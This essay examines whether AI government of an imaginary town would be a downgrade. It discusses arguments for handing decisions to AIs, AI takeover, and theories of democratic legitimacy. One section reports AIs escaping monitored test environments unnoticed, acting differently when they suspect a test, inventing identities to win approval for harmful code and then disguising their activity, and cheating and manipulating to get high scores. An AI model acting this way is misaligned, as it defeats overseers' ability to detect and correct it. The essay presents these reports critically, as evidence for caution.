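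The town could not tell which row of the table it was in. It would learn the cost of the AI's ordinary mistakes within a few budgets, but ten years without a disaster would hardly distinguish a 1% yearly risk of disaster from a 0.4% risk. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 90% at the higher risk and 96% at the lower.

We would learn more by watching 1,000 towns for a year, since we would expect about ten disasters at the higher risk and four at the lower. But that works only if the towns make their mistakes independently, and they would not if they all used the same AI.

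## The case that AI would govern better

An AI that had far fewer disasters than the council would be the better government for the imaginary town, even if nobody could overrule it. The fullest argument that AIs could reach that standard is *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a June 2026 essay by Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog and was then a visiting scholar at Forethought. Adelstein thinks AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, provided they are "reflective", meaning that they study moral arguments carefully and sometimes change their values as a result.

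### Virtue, competence and speed

Adelstein expects AIs to become more virtuous than people, because developers can train an AI to be kind and honest, whereas evolution shaped human character without regard for morality. He suspects he would already prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to do the job. He also expects AIs to be better at problems such as dividing resources in space or stopping small groups from threatening whole civilisations. Some of these problems may develop too fast for people to respond.

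Human societies also have a bad moral record. Adelstein quotes Evan Williams's challenge to name one society, other than our own, that did not oppress people for their race, sex or religion, fight unnecessary wars or torture prisoners. Adelstein says it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid grave errors. He suggests that one such error is the neglect of wild animals, which make up almost all sentient beings but count for nothing in most decisions. He fears people will neglect digital minds in the same way.

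He doubts that AI advice alone would fix such errors. Many people who conclude they should stop eating meat or give away most of their money carry on as before. People also tend to make the moral changes they mind least, so the errors left after years of good advice would be the ones they most resist correcting.

The historical record is good evidence that today's institutions are making serious moral errors, but weaker evidence that AIs would avoid them, because AIs learn from what people have written, including their prejudices. People have also corrected such errors without a wiser ruler telling them to. They abolished slavery and gave women the vote, although both took far too long.

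A reflective AI might also reach moral conclusions that people find alien. Adelstein replies that human values will change beyond recognition anyway unless somebody locks them in, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. If nobody guides the change, he expects the values that spread most easily to win, whether or not they are good. This reply is strong over thousands of years but much weaker over the next few decades, because accepting that our great-grandchildren will disagree with us about morality gives us no reason to let an AI overrule us now.

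The argument rests largely on how much value is at stake. Adelstein guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral theories would have less than 10% of the value of the best possible future. If people stay in charge, he expects that no particular values will steer the future, and he guesses that such a future would have less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Together, these guesses put the human future at under 1% of the value of the best one. Even if it were exactly 1%, handing control to AI would be worth twice as much in expectation as keeping people in charge, given a 2% chance of the best future and a 98% chance of a worthless one.

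If Adelstein's lopsided guesses are right, they would justify almost any gamble that couldn't be postponed, but he offers no calculation to support them. They don't justify handing off to AI today, because people can wait. If fifty years of research raised the chance of the best future from 2% to 50%, handing off now would lose nearly all of the expected value. Adelstein says his essay is mainly about whether to hand off, and he sets strict conditions for doing so.

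### Six conditions and a bargain

Before people hand over most critical decisions, Adelstein would look for all of the following:

1. Alignment: strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, either because they behave well when they have important chances to misbehave or because researchers can read their motives from the inside.
2. Philosophical aptitude: the AIs look for moral truths, sometimes disagree with people, and change their minds when they meet new evidence.
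3. No lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values.
4. Coherence: their preferences stay stable over time and change only for good reasons.
5. Intelligence: they are clever enough for the decisions in question, and immensely cleverer than people before they take over most of them.
6. Testing: they have already made good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and people have spent a period making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with them.

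He also proposes a bargain in which people would keep complete control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, while reflective AIs decided how to use the rest of the universe. He thinks both sides would get most of what they want, because ordinary morality is mainly about what happens near Earth, and nobody could reach the distant resources for a very long time. He admits that some uses of those resources might still horrify people.

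The bargain makes his moral argument less relevant to the town, because people who keep the solar system also keep its flood walls and swimming pools. The remaining reason to let an AI write the budget is that it might make fewer mistakes. The bargain would also be hard to enforce. AIs with most of the universe's resources could presumably take the solar system too, so people would be relying on the AIs' good character.

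### Whether people should keep a veto

A common alternative is to let AIs advise and people decide. Adelstein accepts this for a transitional period. But he argues that once AIs make better decisions than people, they will usually be right when the two disagree, so a human veto will mostly block good decisions. He compares this to giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

A hypothetical example shows when he is right. Suppose the town's AI makes 100 recommendations and five are bad. Blocking a good recommendation also counts as a mistake.

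| How the council uses its veto | Bad recommendations blocked | Good recommendations blocked | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Often, with little understanding | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| Only when the error looks obvious | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The council that often overrules the AI makes things much worse, as Adelstein predicts, but the one that blocks only obvious errors still helps a little. It helps more if some errors are very expensive. Suppose one of the five bad recommendations would cost $2 million, and each good one the council blocks costs $100,000. The council that blocks only obvious errors has a 40% chance of catching the expensive one, so it saves $800,000 on average and loses $100,000 by blocking good recommendations. The council that often overrules the AI saves $400,000 on average and loses $900,000. A veto is worth keeping only if its holders can recognise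 at least some disasters and leave most other recommendations alone.

The comparison with Carlsen also assumes that he is trying to win. If a gambler had paid him to lose, letting a beginner veto single moves would hardly help, but his team would benefit from being able to replace him. Similarly, people can have good reason to keep the power to dismiss an AI government even if they should stop second-guessing its budgets. Adelstein partly agrees, since he wants an early handoff to include a legal way for people to take back control, something like a constitutional convention.

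He also objects that people, if kept in charge, would ignore the AIs' most important moral advice and would be too slow. Slowness is a good reason to let an AI close a floodgate in a storm, but a poor reason to let it decide whether the town should have a pool, since residents can take months to decide that.

### If somebody seizes power

A different argument compares AI with human tyrants. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that it would be less bad for an AI to take over the world for itself than for a person or small group to do so with AI's help.

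He observes that today's AIs are more patient, honest and selfless than most people, because developers reward them for it, while evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty. But most AIs and most people would not seize power, so the relevant comparison is between those that would. Suppose that on a scale of moral character from 0 to 100, AIs average 70 and people average 50, and only those below 20 would seize power. If AIs vary more than people do, the AIs below 20 might average 5, compared with 12 for the people below 20. An AI that seized power would then typically be worse than a person who did, even though AIs are better on average.

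Davidson thinks this is less of a problem than it looks. An AI's willingness to seize power depends mostly on whether it accepts rules and correction, and training could fail to make it accept them yet still give it decent goals. But people who seize power are likely to be callous and self-absorbed, and some would be cruel out of revenge or for pleasure. He also expects an AI able to take over the world to avoid stupid, harmful mistakes, although a dictator who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

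He raises a serious doubt about his own argument. Future AIs will probably spend most of their training on automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward productivity more than kindness. AIs trained this way might use the future for something with little value to people. One commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* added that AIs trained by reward have often learned goals quite different from what their trainers intended. The commenter also thought an AI would be much more likely than a dictator to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants that. Unlike dictatorship, extinction leaves no chance of later improvement. Another commenter replied that a dictator who found AIs better company than humans might get rid of most people too.

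Whoever is right about this, Davidson is comparing AI with a person who sought absolute power and got it, not with a working democracy. That ruler faces no elections and isn't bound by courts. The institutions that can stop a bad leader from doing the most harm have already failed in this scenario, so one could accept his conclusion and still think an AI ruler would be far worse than the town's council. His argument matters most for deciding how to divide effort between preventing coups by AIs and preventing coups by people who use them.

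A handoff also differs from a takeover in how the AI gets its power. Seizing power is a bad sign because the AI has to break the rules people set for it. When people hand over power because the AI has convinced them it deserves it, that is a good sign only if they can judge whether it does.

### Checking an AI's moral philosophy

In the comments Forethought published under Adelstein's essay, one reader said they had asked an AI to criticise the essay, and it put verification at the top of its list of flaws. Philosophers can't agree on population ethics, the study of how many people there should be and how well off, so they can't write a test on it that includes the right answers.

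Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, takes up this problem in a second essay, *Can AI do philosophy?* He grants that people generally can't verify philosophical answers, but points out that they seem to know many things they can't verify directly, such as that the universe is more than five minutes old. He also sees no reason why AIs trained to do philosophy shouldn't do it better than humans, since evolution did not design us for it. He rates the philosophy of current models above that of most undergraduates and below that of doctoral students. He thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that we could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

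One of his plans for checking their work is to have human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reach, and then have the best of those AIs grade the next generation. The plan relies on the fact that good philosophy is easier to recognise than to produce.

Small errors could add up on a long ladder. If each generation has a 90% chance of choosing a successor that really is better, the chance that ten steps all go well is only 35%. At 99% per step, it is 90%. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for a Forethought podcast, doubted that this kind of repeated self-assessment works well enough. Another danger raised on the podcast was that graders would mark down conclusions that seemed weird to them. The ladder would then produce AIs with conventional morals, even though the reason for consulting them was to find out where conventional morals are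 wrong.

Adelstein is more hopeful about a plan from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several AIs with different styles of reasoning. Some might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and others on simple general principles. The developers would test which style did best on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the moral questions to the AI that used it.

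In the town, this would mean choosing the AI that best predicted the last ten floods and asking it whether the council owes more to future residents than to present swimmers. A good record on floods would show that the AI weighs evidence well, but not that it starts from the right moral intuitions. Adelstein acknowledges this gap and suggests combining several methods and trusting the AIs where they agree. Agreement would be good evidence if the AIs had reached it independently, but models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes.

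In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar avoids the problem by testing whether a model's moral reasoning is reasonable, rather than whether its answers are right. Reasonable here means giving a good argument for a conclusion within the range that people in a democracy can accept. In an early test with 12 short moral cases, judges rated the models' answers at least as highly as the human ones, without knowing which were which.

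A larger test used 1,000 cases for which philosophers had written detailed marking schemes. The best models scored only 60% to 70%, but nobody knew how well a person would have done. So Lazar and a colleague had models write their own marking schemes, following the same instructions as the philosophers. The best of these scored up to 89% against the philosophers' schemes and contained fewer ambiguous criteria. Lazar concludes that reasoning about a single written case is "either solved or solvable".

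Governing requires more than this. As Lazar points out, whoever writes up a moral problem in a few hundred words has already decided which facts matter, but a government has to decide that for itself. Dennis, Quan and Slavkovik also found, in their survey of existing tests, that the field lacks agreed standards for comparing AIs' moral competence.

One of Lazar's results counts against the claim that AIs would correct society's moral errors. His team asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, where helping would harm nobody. They mixed in requests that a model ought to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate, while Grok helped with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished the two better, but every model in the study was too inclined to defend bad rules. Many of the worst practices in history were legal at the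 time, and a government with this habit would have enforced them. Lazar attributes the habit to the models' training rather than their abilities, and thinks developers could change it.

Adelstein also makes a weaker claim, that AIs could miss the moral truth and still be more level-headed than the people who would otherwise decide. This is easier to defend because we can check it just by comparing AIs with actual officials. But an AI that is merely sensible would not bring the enormous gains that make his argument forceful, so there would be less reason to give up the power to correct it.

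### Lock-in and loyalty

If power passes to AIs, their values could become permanent. Adelstein replies that leaving power with people carries the same risk, since people have kept harmful institutions for very long periods. He would train AIs to worry about making any values permanent, and says that current models, when asked, already seem more worried about this than most people. But the risks are not equal, because people who keep power can still hand it over later, and once they have, they may need the AIs' cooperation to get it back.

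His conditions are also in tension. One reader asked how an AI could be aligned with human values but willing to reject them if it found they were wrong. Adelstein would tell the AI to pursue whatever is objectively best, or a fair compromise between human values if nothing is. An AI that changed its values for good reasons would then still be doing what people had asked. But an AI whose values had gone wrong could tell the town that its old values were mistaken, and so could an AI that had made a moral discovery. The filter Dai imagined had the same problem, because it could not distinguish corruption from progress in a friend's moral views.

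An AI might also serve whoever built it. To prevent this, Adelstein proposes that governments forbid powerful AIs that promote one organisation's interests, or that an international project build the AIs that will make the most important decisions. Another safeguard would be to require the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to agree on a plan before it went ahead, with independent investigators checking for collusion. Each company's AI could then block plans that favoured a rival.

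The most persistent critic in the comments that Forethought published still objected that companies and states can rewrite an AI's whole character, which nobody can do to a person. They could build a virtuous AI, wait until people had given it power, and then change it. Adelstein answered that an AI under a company's control presumably wouldn't be virtuous, and that if a state made its AIs virtuous, he saw no clear reason to object to their making decisions. This addresses how the AI is built, but the critic was worried about what happens after the handoff, when the AI's good character protects nobody if someone can still edit it.

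Human institutions have the same weakness in a milder form. Someone who wants to corrupt the town has to bribe or replace several councillors, a judge and a newspaper editor, any of whom might report it. If copies of one AI did all these jobs, a single change to the model could corrupt them all. Adelstein's requirement that rival models agree is therefore one of the more useful parts of his proposal, as long as nobody can control all the models.

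### How far today's AIs meet the conditions

The evidence of alignment that Adelstein wants is becoming harder to collect. Developers commonly use one AI to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes what the institute has learned from testing new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

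One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit was about six minutes. The institute also told models to try to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment while a monitor watched only their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all its runs.

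Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs. Suppose the town thinks its AI has a 50% chance of being trustworthy. A trustworthy AI always passes an honesty test, and an untrustworthy one passes only when it recognises the test. If an untrustworthy AI would recognise 10% of tests, one pass raises the chance that the town's AI is trustworthy to 91%. If it would recognise 96%, one pass raises the chance to only 51%, and ten passes in a row raise it to 60%.

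The example exaggerates the problem, because a model that wonders whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or may behave the same way regardless. In its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic looked for an effect on behaviour using tools that read the model's internal states. Awareness of being tested seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. But Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without that information, nobody outside the company can work out how much to discount the model's good results.

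Examining a model's internals to identify its motives would avoid this problem, and it is the other kind of evidence Adelstein would accept. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's researchers have moved from trying to understand models completely to more immediate safety work, partly because models' written reasoning may become less revealing. He also writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

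Poor generalisation is a particular problem in government, where situations keep arising that nobody trained for. Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that people rely on philosophy to decide how to extend their concepts to new situations, and that AIs will have to do a lot of this too. An AI that is kind to a user asking about a quarrel might not be kind when deciding which streets to leave unprotected from a flood.

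Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that AIs under test hacked several real organisations in the summer of 2026. In one of the UK institute's tests, an agent invented several identities to persuade a real person to approve harmful code, and when someone objected, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. These AIs were taking tests of hacking ability, in some cases without the usual safeguards, so the incidents don't show how an AI would behave while writing a budget. But people took at least several days to notice each incident, and sometimes weeks or months, so a town that relied on noticing its AI's misconduct would need to be much quicker.

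In 2021 Paul Christiano did not think it especially hard in principle to defend people against manipulation, but he has since become much more worried about alignment. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Punishing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet. He would put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in two if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. That figure is a judgement, but the problem he describes matters for any test of AI government, because an AI that pursues high scores will do well on whatever the town measures.

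Current AIs are less coherent than Adelstein's argument requires. Lazar and his colleagues took 100 statements, wrote seven versions of each, with every version clearly better than the last, and had models choose between these and unrelated alternatives. Suppose a model prefers a wall that protects 1,000 houses to one that protects 100. If it chose the smaller wall over a new school in most trials, it should choose the larger wall over the school at least as often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this kind of consistency, while a model that hadn't yet been trained as an assistant scored 10%. The best models were less consistent on statements that were less similar to their alignment training, which fits Lindsey's observation.

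The results on intelligence are far better but uneven. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still falls well behind in parts of many tasks. When told to start a business, the model screened 22 ideas, chose a newsletter for equipment sellers, and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. This is an impressive start on the kind of low-stakes trial Adelstein has in mind, but it doesn't show that the business would make money or that the model would run it honestly.

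An AI's judgement may also lag behind its raw ability. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi finds that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but such a weakness would be serious in a government, where the hardest problem is often working out what people want.

Adelstein would not treat any of this as an objection in principle. He says that in 500 years we will either know whether we have solved alignment or be dead, and that people can hand over more decisions to AI as their confidence grows. But by his own conditions, no government should hand its high-stakes decisions to AI now. More research time will help only if methods for checking AIs improve faster than the AIs do, and in the UK institute's tests the newest models were harder to check than their predecessors.

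## Whether self-government matters apart from good decisions

Suppose an AI made better decisions than the imaginary town's council on every issue, by standards the residents accepted, and made so few mistakes that the power to correct it would prevent almost no harm. The case that AI rule is a downgrade would then be very weak, because it rests on the loss of that power. But the residents would no longer govern themselves, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss in itself.

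In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal scholar John Danaher discusses theories of legitimacy, the property that gives a decision-maker a right to rule. Legitimacy depends only on results in instrumental theories, and on how people reach decisions in procedural ones. Danaher combines the two because each has odd consequences alone. Someone who cared only about results might accept cruelty to witnesses if it made verdicts more accurate, while someone who cared only about procedure might accept a respectful process that reliably led to disaster.

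### If only results count

The simplest argument for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, has three premises, as listed on Bleeding Heart Libertarians: some political decisions are better than others, some people know better which those are, and their superior knowledge justifies giving them power over everyone else. The third premise is the doubtful one, and the philosopher Jason Brennan tries to do without it. He argues that ignorance can disqualify people from power even if knowledge entitles nobody to it. The economist Bryan Caplan discusses this claim in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*.

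1. Voters impose decisions on other people by force.
2. Nobody should have to submit to serious decisions that others make incompetently, just as no defendant should have to accept the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence.
3. Many voters are too ignorant or irrational to decide competently.
4. So they should not have power over others, and epistocracy is less unjust than giving everyone a vote.

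This supports AI government less than it may seem. It rules out incompetent rulers but doesn't require choosing the most competent one, and a competent council does not become incompetent because a better AI exists. Standards of competence can rise, however. A doctor who practised as people did in 1900 would be dangerous today, and a council that ignored an excellent AI might be negligent. But the council could meet the higher standard by taking the AI's advice and still making the decision itself.

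Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues more directly for AI government. He imagines a society that finds a magical box of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. In rigorous tests it has done much better than human experts and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons.

Sætra thinks a society should judge policies by its basic values and carry out whichever policies serve those values best. He also thinks AI could become better than people at finding those policies, at least in areas such as engineering and economics. If both claims are right, AI should have the power to make policy. He didn't think the AI of 2020 was good enough, and asked only whether AI should have this power if it were.

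He has answers for people who find this repellent. To those who say that people need politics to flourish, he points out that few take much part in it now. He also argues that a ban on machines making decisions that affect human wellbeing would rule out brake assist in cars. He would still have people choose society's basic values democratically, and he insists on human oversight and on backup systems in case the AI fails or people want less of it.

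Basic values alone don't settle a budget. The town might vote that homes should be dry and that everyone should have somewhere to swim. Suppose that each year mending the wall would save ten cellars and the pool provides 3,000 swims. If one flooded cellar counts as much as 200 lost swims, the wall is worth 2,000 swims and the town should keep the pool. At 400 swims per cellar, the wall is worth 4,000 and the pool should close. Choosing that number is the moral decision, so the AI does only the arithmetic if the residents choose it, but makes the decision itself if it chooses the number for them.

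People can sometimes set such numbers. Sætra cites WeBuildAI, a project in which participants helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. The project improved both the service's efficiency and its perceived fairness. But a whole government would need thousands of these choices, and residents would soon delegate most of them.

According to the University of Oslo, Sætra has since argued that people who value human involvement in politics may need new and stronger defences of it. The philosophers David Estlund and Niko Kolodny had already offered defences that don't require democracy to produce the best results.

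### What makes the expert the boss

In an exchange with Caplan in Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund objected to rule by experts by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis. Estlund denies that expertise can supply it, and gives his reason in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009).

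1. Nobody may rule others by force without a justification that every reasonable point of view could accept.
2. However wise the proposed rulers are, some reasonable people could doubt it.
3. So wisdom alone gives nobody authority, even when it is real.

A racist who wants to dominate other races doesn't count as reasonable here, but someone can be reasonable and still be mistaken. Estlund says that even if the pope has a direct line to God, it does not follow that Catholics may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

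In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund examines John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He grants that education helps people rule well, but argues that educated people may share other faults that cancel the benefit. A government could correct for race, class and gender by choosing a representative sample of graduates. Someone could still suspect that the sample contained a higher proportion of racists than the general population, or shared a bias that nobody had thought of. Given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, Estlund doesn't think we can dismiss that suspicion as crazy.

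Part of this objection disappears when the expert is an AI. Estlund opposes ranking some citizens above others, and an AI need not be a citizen. People don't feel demeaned because a calculator is better at sums. The town could also test an AI on 1,000 old budgets, which it could hardly do with a graduate. But the town would have more reason to suspect an AI of unknown biases, because a company trained it and its mind is less familiar than a graduate's.

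A long record of success could eventually make some doubts about an AI's judgment unreasonable. Estlund notes that even Aristotle, who usually thought that many people judge better than one, would have let a single person rule if that person was so superior that nobody else had anything to add. If the AI's flood walls had held for fifty years, it might be unreasonable to doubt its engineering. But no record could settle whether dry cellars matter more than swimming, so Estlund's objection would hold longest on questions of value.

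One reply is that reasonable people can doubt democracy too. Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would defeat democracy and every other plausible form of government. Caplan similarly complained that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of economists would. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund agreed that majorities are bosses, but said he had never claimed that all bosses are illegitimate.

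Estlund thinks democracy gets its authority the way a jury does. If a proper trial convicts a prisoner whom the jailer believes is innocent, the jailer still shouldn't free him, because trials tend to reach the right verdict, although they sometimes fail. Flipping a coin would treat every defendant equally, but nobody would owe the result the same respect. So accuracy matters, but the method doesn't have to be the most accurate one available. He thinks democracy is the most accurate of the methods that all reasonable people can accept.

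Mulligan's objection still has force because the dispute depends almost entirely on which objections count as reasonable, and Estlund leaves that largely open. Estlund can point to one real difference, in a passage that Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote. Majority rule doesn't formally and permanently place some people under others, so people who lose one vote may win the next. Landa and Pevnick doubt that this also describes representative democracy, in which officials hold powers that other citizens lack.

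If Estlund is right, an AI that took over a town because it made better decisions would be a downgrade even if every budget improved, since residents would have excellent reasons to believe what it told them but no duty to obey it.

### Being ruled by a superior

In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) rejects several familiar defences of democracy, including that it gives people what they want and that it makes them self-governing. For Kolodny (2023), what matters is that no one should stand above or below anyone else. Sharp (2023) reconstructs this argument in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, a review of Kolodny's book.

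1. Everyone has a claim not to stand below another person in a social hierarchy.
2. The state has final and inescapable power over people, and the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".
3. So people have a complaint against the state unless something prevents its officials from being their superiors.
4. Democracy helps to prevent this by giving everyone an equal opportunity to influence how officials use their power.

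Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, holds that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. A king who ruled the residents would be their superior, and would wrong them by ruling, even if he were kind and never harmed anyone. If an AI is merely a machine, the residents are no more inferior to it than they are to the river, so it could issue the same orders without wronging them.

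But people usually control machines. If a company can retrain the town's AI, its directors are in the king's position, and the residents may not know their names. A hierarchy could also exist without anyone in control. Kolodny points out that in a caste system a person may have no individual master and still be inferior to everyone in the higher caste. An AI that gave more weight to some residents' wishes could create a similar hierarchy. His complaint would no longer apply only if the AI served everyone equally and nobody controlled it, and many residents would find an AI that nobody controlled alarming for other reasons.

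A conscious AI would be harder to classify, because Kolodny contrasts natural individuals with collectives and artificial persons, and a digital mind doesn't clearly belong to either group. If it could have social standing of its own, it could be superior to the people it governed, so evidence that it was conscious would make its rule more objectionable.

Sharp mainly criticizes Kolodny for never saying what interest the claim against inferiority protects. We can explain why people want better lives, but Kolodny seems to treat the wish not to have a superior as basic. Estlund argues that views of this kind cannot avoid the question of who knows best. That seems right if the claim against inferiority is one moral reason among several, because someone could then agree that having a superior is bad and still accept one in exchange for a century without floods.

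### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. He argues that decision procedures are legitimate only if people can participate in and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by making both harder. This can happen without machines seizing power, as people adopt the systems for their speed and accuracy and gradually lose track of how they work.

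Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to any free space, so unrelated products sit side by side. The workers know this saves time and reduces waste, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. A resident who knows only that the budget AI "minimises harm" is in much the same position. Danaher thinks citizens need to be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision, though not every technical detail.

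*Will AI turn voters into livestock?* recounts the historian Yuval Noah Harari's comparison of people under AI governance to cows. A cow can watch people and understand some of what they do, but it knows nothing of the markets and laws that determine what happens to it. Jakobson, who wrote the paper, believes democracy rests on people's right to decide what kind of society they live in, even when they decide slowly and inconsistently.

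Sætra is less troubled. He argues that politicians already rely on economists whose models they can't follow, and judge the advice by its results. Danaher replies that an existing problem doesn't justify accepting a worse version of it. Sætra is comparing AI with present arrangements, while Danaher is comparing it with what citizens are owed.

Danaher expects that using human review to solve the problem would bring back rule by experts, because hardly anyone else could do the reviewing. Giving each resident a personal AI to explain the town's AI would make residents depend on whoever built the personal AI.

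Opacity is a matter of degree, though, and human governments can be opaque too. A king can refuse to explain himself, and a council can meet behind closed doors. Danaher was writing in 2016 about systems that often couldn't explain their outputs at all. Today's AIs explain their decisions fluently, although the explanation may not give the real cause. Residents could partly check by rerunning the AI with a different price for the wall to see whether it still closed the pool, which they can't do with a councillor. Danaher also accepts that better results may outweigh some loss of understanding, for instance if algorithms catch more tax evaders. On his view, an opaque AI brings a real loss but is a downgrade overall only if the gains are too small to make up for it.

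Accountability is harder to restore by testing. A human expert who fails can lose a job and a reputation, and even a hereditary king, who may lose neither, can feel ashamed. In *Against Moral Deference*, Yang (2026) uses Aristotle's two conditions for responsibility, that an agent controls its action and that it knows what it is doing. Yang thinks an advanced AI might meet the first but not the second, because noticing what matters morally takes feelings such as pity and shame.

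Yang is optimistic because people who can't pass responsibility to an AI have a reason to keep judging for themselves. But Yang may underestimate how much officials like to avoid blame. Sætra suggests making the AI's producers liable or appointing a human council to oversee it. Liability would give a company a reason to prevent floods, but a flooded resident would still need someone to explain why the town had left her street unprotected. A council could do that only if it understood the decision well enough to defend it.

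### An AI that nobody overrules

Suppose a majority of residents could overrule the town's AI at any time, but none has done so in thirty years. The residents resemble the child king with his vizier, except that there are thousands of them. If only results matter, they have lost nothing.

For the other views, it matters why nobody objected. The residents may have read every budget and liked it, or they may have been unable to tell a good one from a bad one. Kolodny requires an equal opportunity for informed and autonomous influence, which residents lack if they can't judge what they are approving. Estlund needs the majority's judgement to be better than chance. Danaher needs people to understand the reasons for decisions. All three could accept this arrangement if the residents were competent to judge the budgets, but would have grounds to call it a downgrade if they weren't.

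The town could hold drills to test whether residents' thirty years of silence meant approval. Every so often, the AI would submit a budget with a serious planted flaw, and officials would stop it from taking effect. If residents rejected eight out of ten of these budgets, their silence would look like approval, but if they rejected none, we could learn almost nothing from it.

### An AI that voters elect

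If residents chose among several AIs every four years, Estlund's question would have an answer, because the winner's authority would come from the vote rather than its expertise. For Brennan, the election is the weak point, since ignorant voters might prefer a charming AI to one that can manage a budget. Someone who cared only about results might think electing an AI a downgrade from installing the best one.

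Kolodny wants representatives to pursue the aims that voters could have predicted at the election. An AI might do this better than a politician, because voters could first test it on hundreds of imaginary budgets. Kolodny even allows that representatives who follow their own judgement might be doing the people's will, if voters elected them for exactly that reason. He calls this a big "if", since voters nearly always have some idea of the policies they will get.

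Regular elections would still not be enough. Sharp observes that someone who joins a million others in choosing their next master is still a servant, and that an elected absolute monarch would not be anyone's equal. As Sharp reads him, Kolodny also requires officials to have no more discretion than their jobs justify and to see themselves as bound to carry out the people's will. An elected AI with unlimited powers would therefore be a downgrade from a council with limited powers, but an AI under the same limits as the council might not be.

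Elections between AIs also create problems that elections between people don't. If three companies supply all the candidates, they may have more influence over the town than its voters do. A company could also change the winner's priorities with a software update during its term. Residents would need control over who could stand, the right to stand themselves, and a new vote whenever a company significantly updated the winner.

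### When digital minds outnumber people

Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, disputes an assumption behind both cases, that only humans have a claim to govern. If digital minds have moral status, he argues, excluding them from politics disenfranchises them too. He cites a rough estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion of them for every human. On his view, then, keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings than a handoff would. He regards political rights for digital minds as an extension of the liberal tradition, even though these minds would eventually make nearly all decisions.

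This is a good reply to people who object to a handoff because it takes away votes. It is less useful as Adelstein's own argument, because he suspects that democratic participation is valuable only as a means to good decisions. If he is right, excluding digital minds wrongs them only when humans neglect their interests, and a society can protect those who don't vote. He notes that few people object to denying children the vote.

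Taken seriously, the argument favours votes for all digital minds, whether or not they are wise, rather than rule by one wise AI. If one AI governed a trillion digital workers, they would be as disenfranchised as the humans.

Nobody knows whether such minds would have moral status. Yang cites Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who put the chance of some AI being conscious to some degree by 2030 at 0.1% or more. Adelstein thinks even a low probability is enough, given how many digital minds there could be. But suppose the town has 10,000 residents and 10 million digital minds, and gives each digital mind a thousandth of a vote to reflect a 0.1% chance that it has moral status. The digital minds would together have as many votes as the residents, though they probably have no interests at all.

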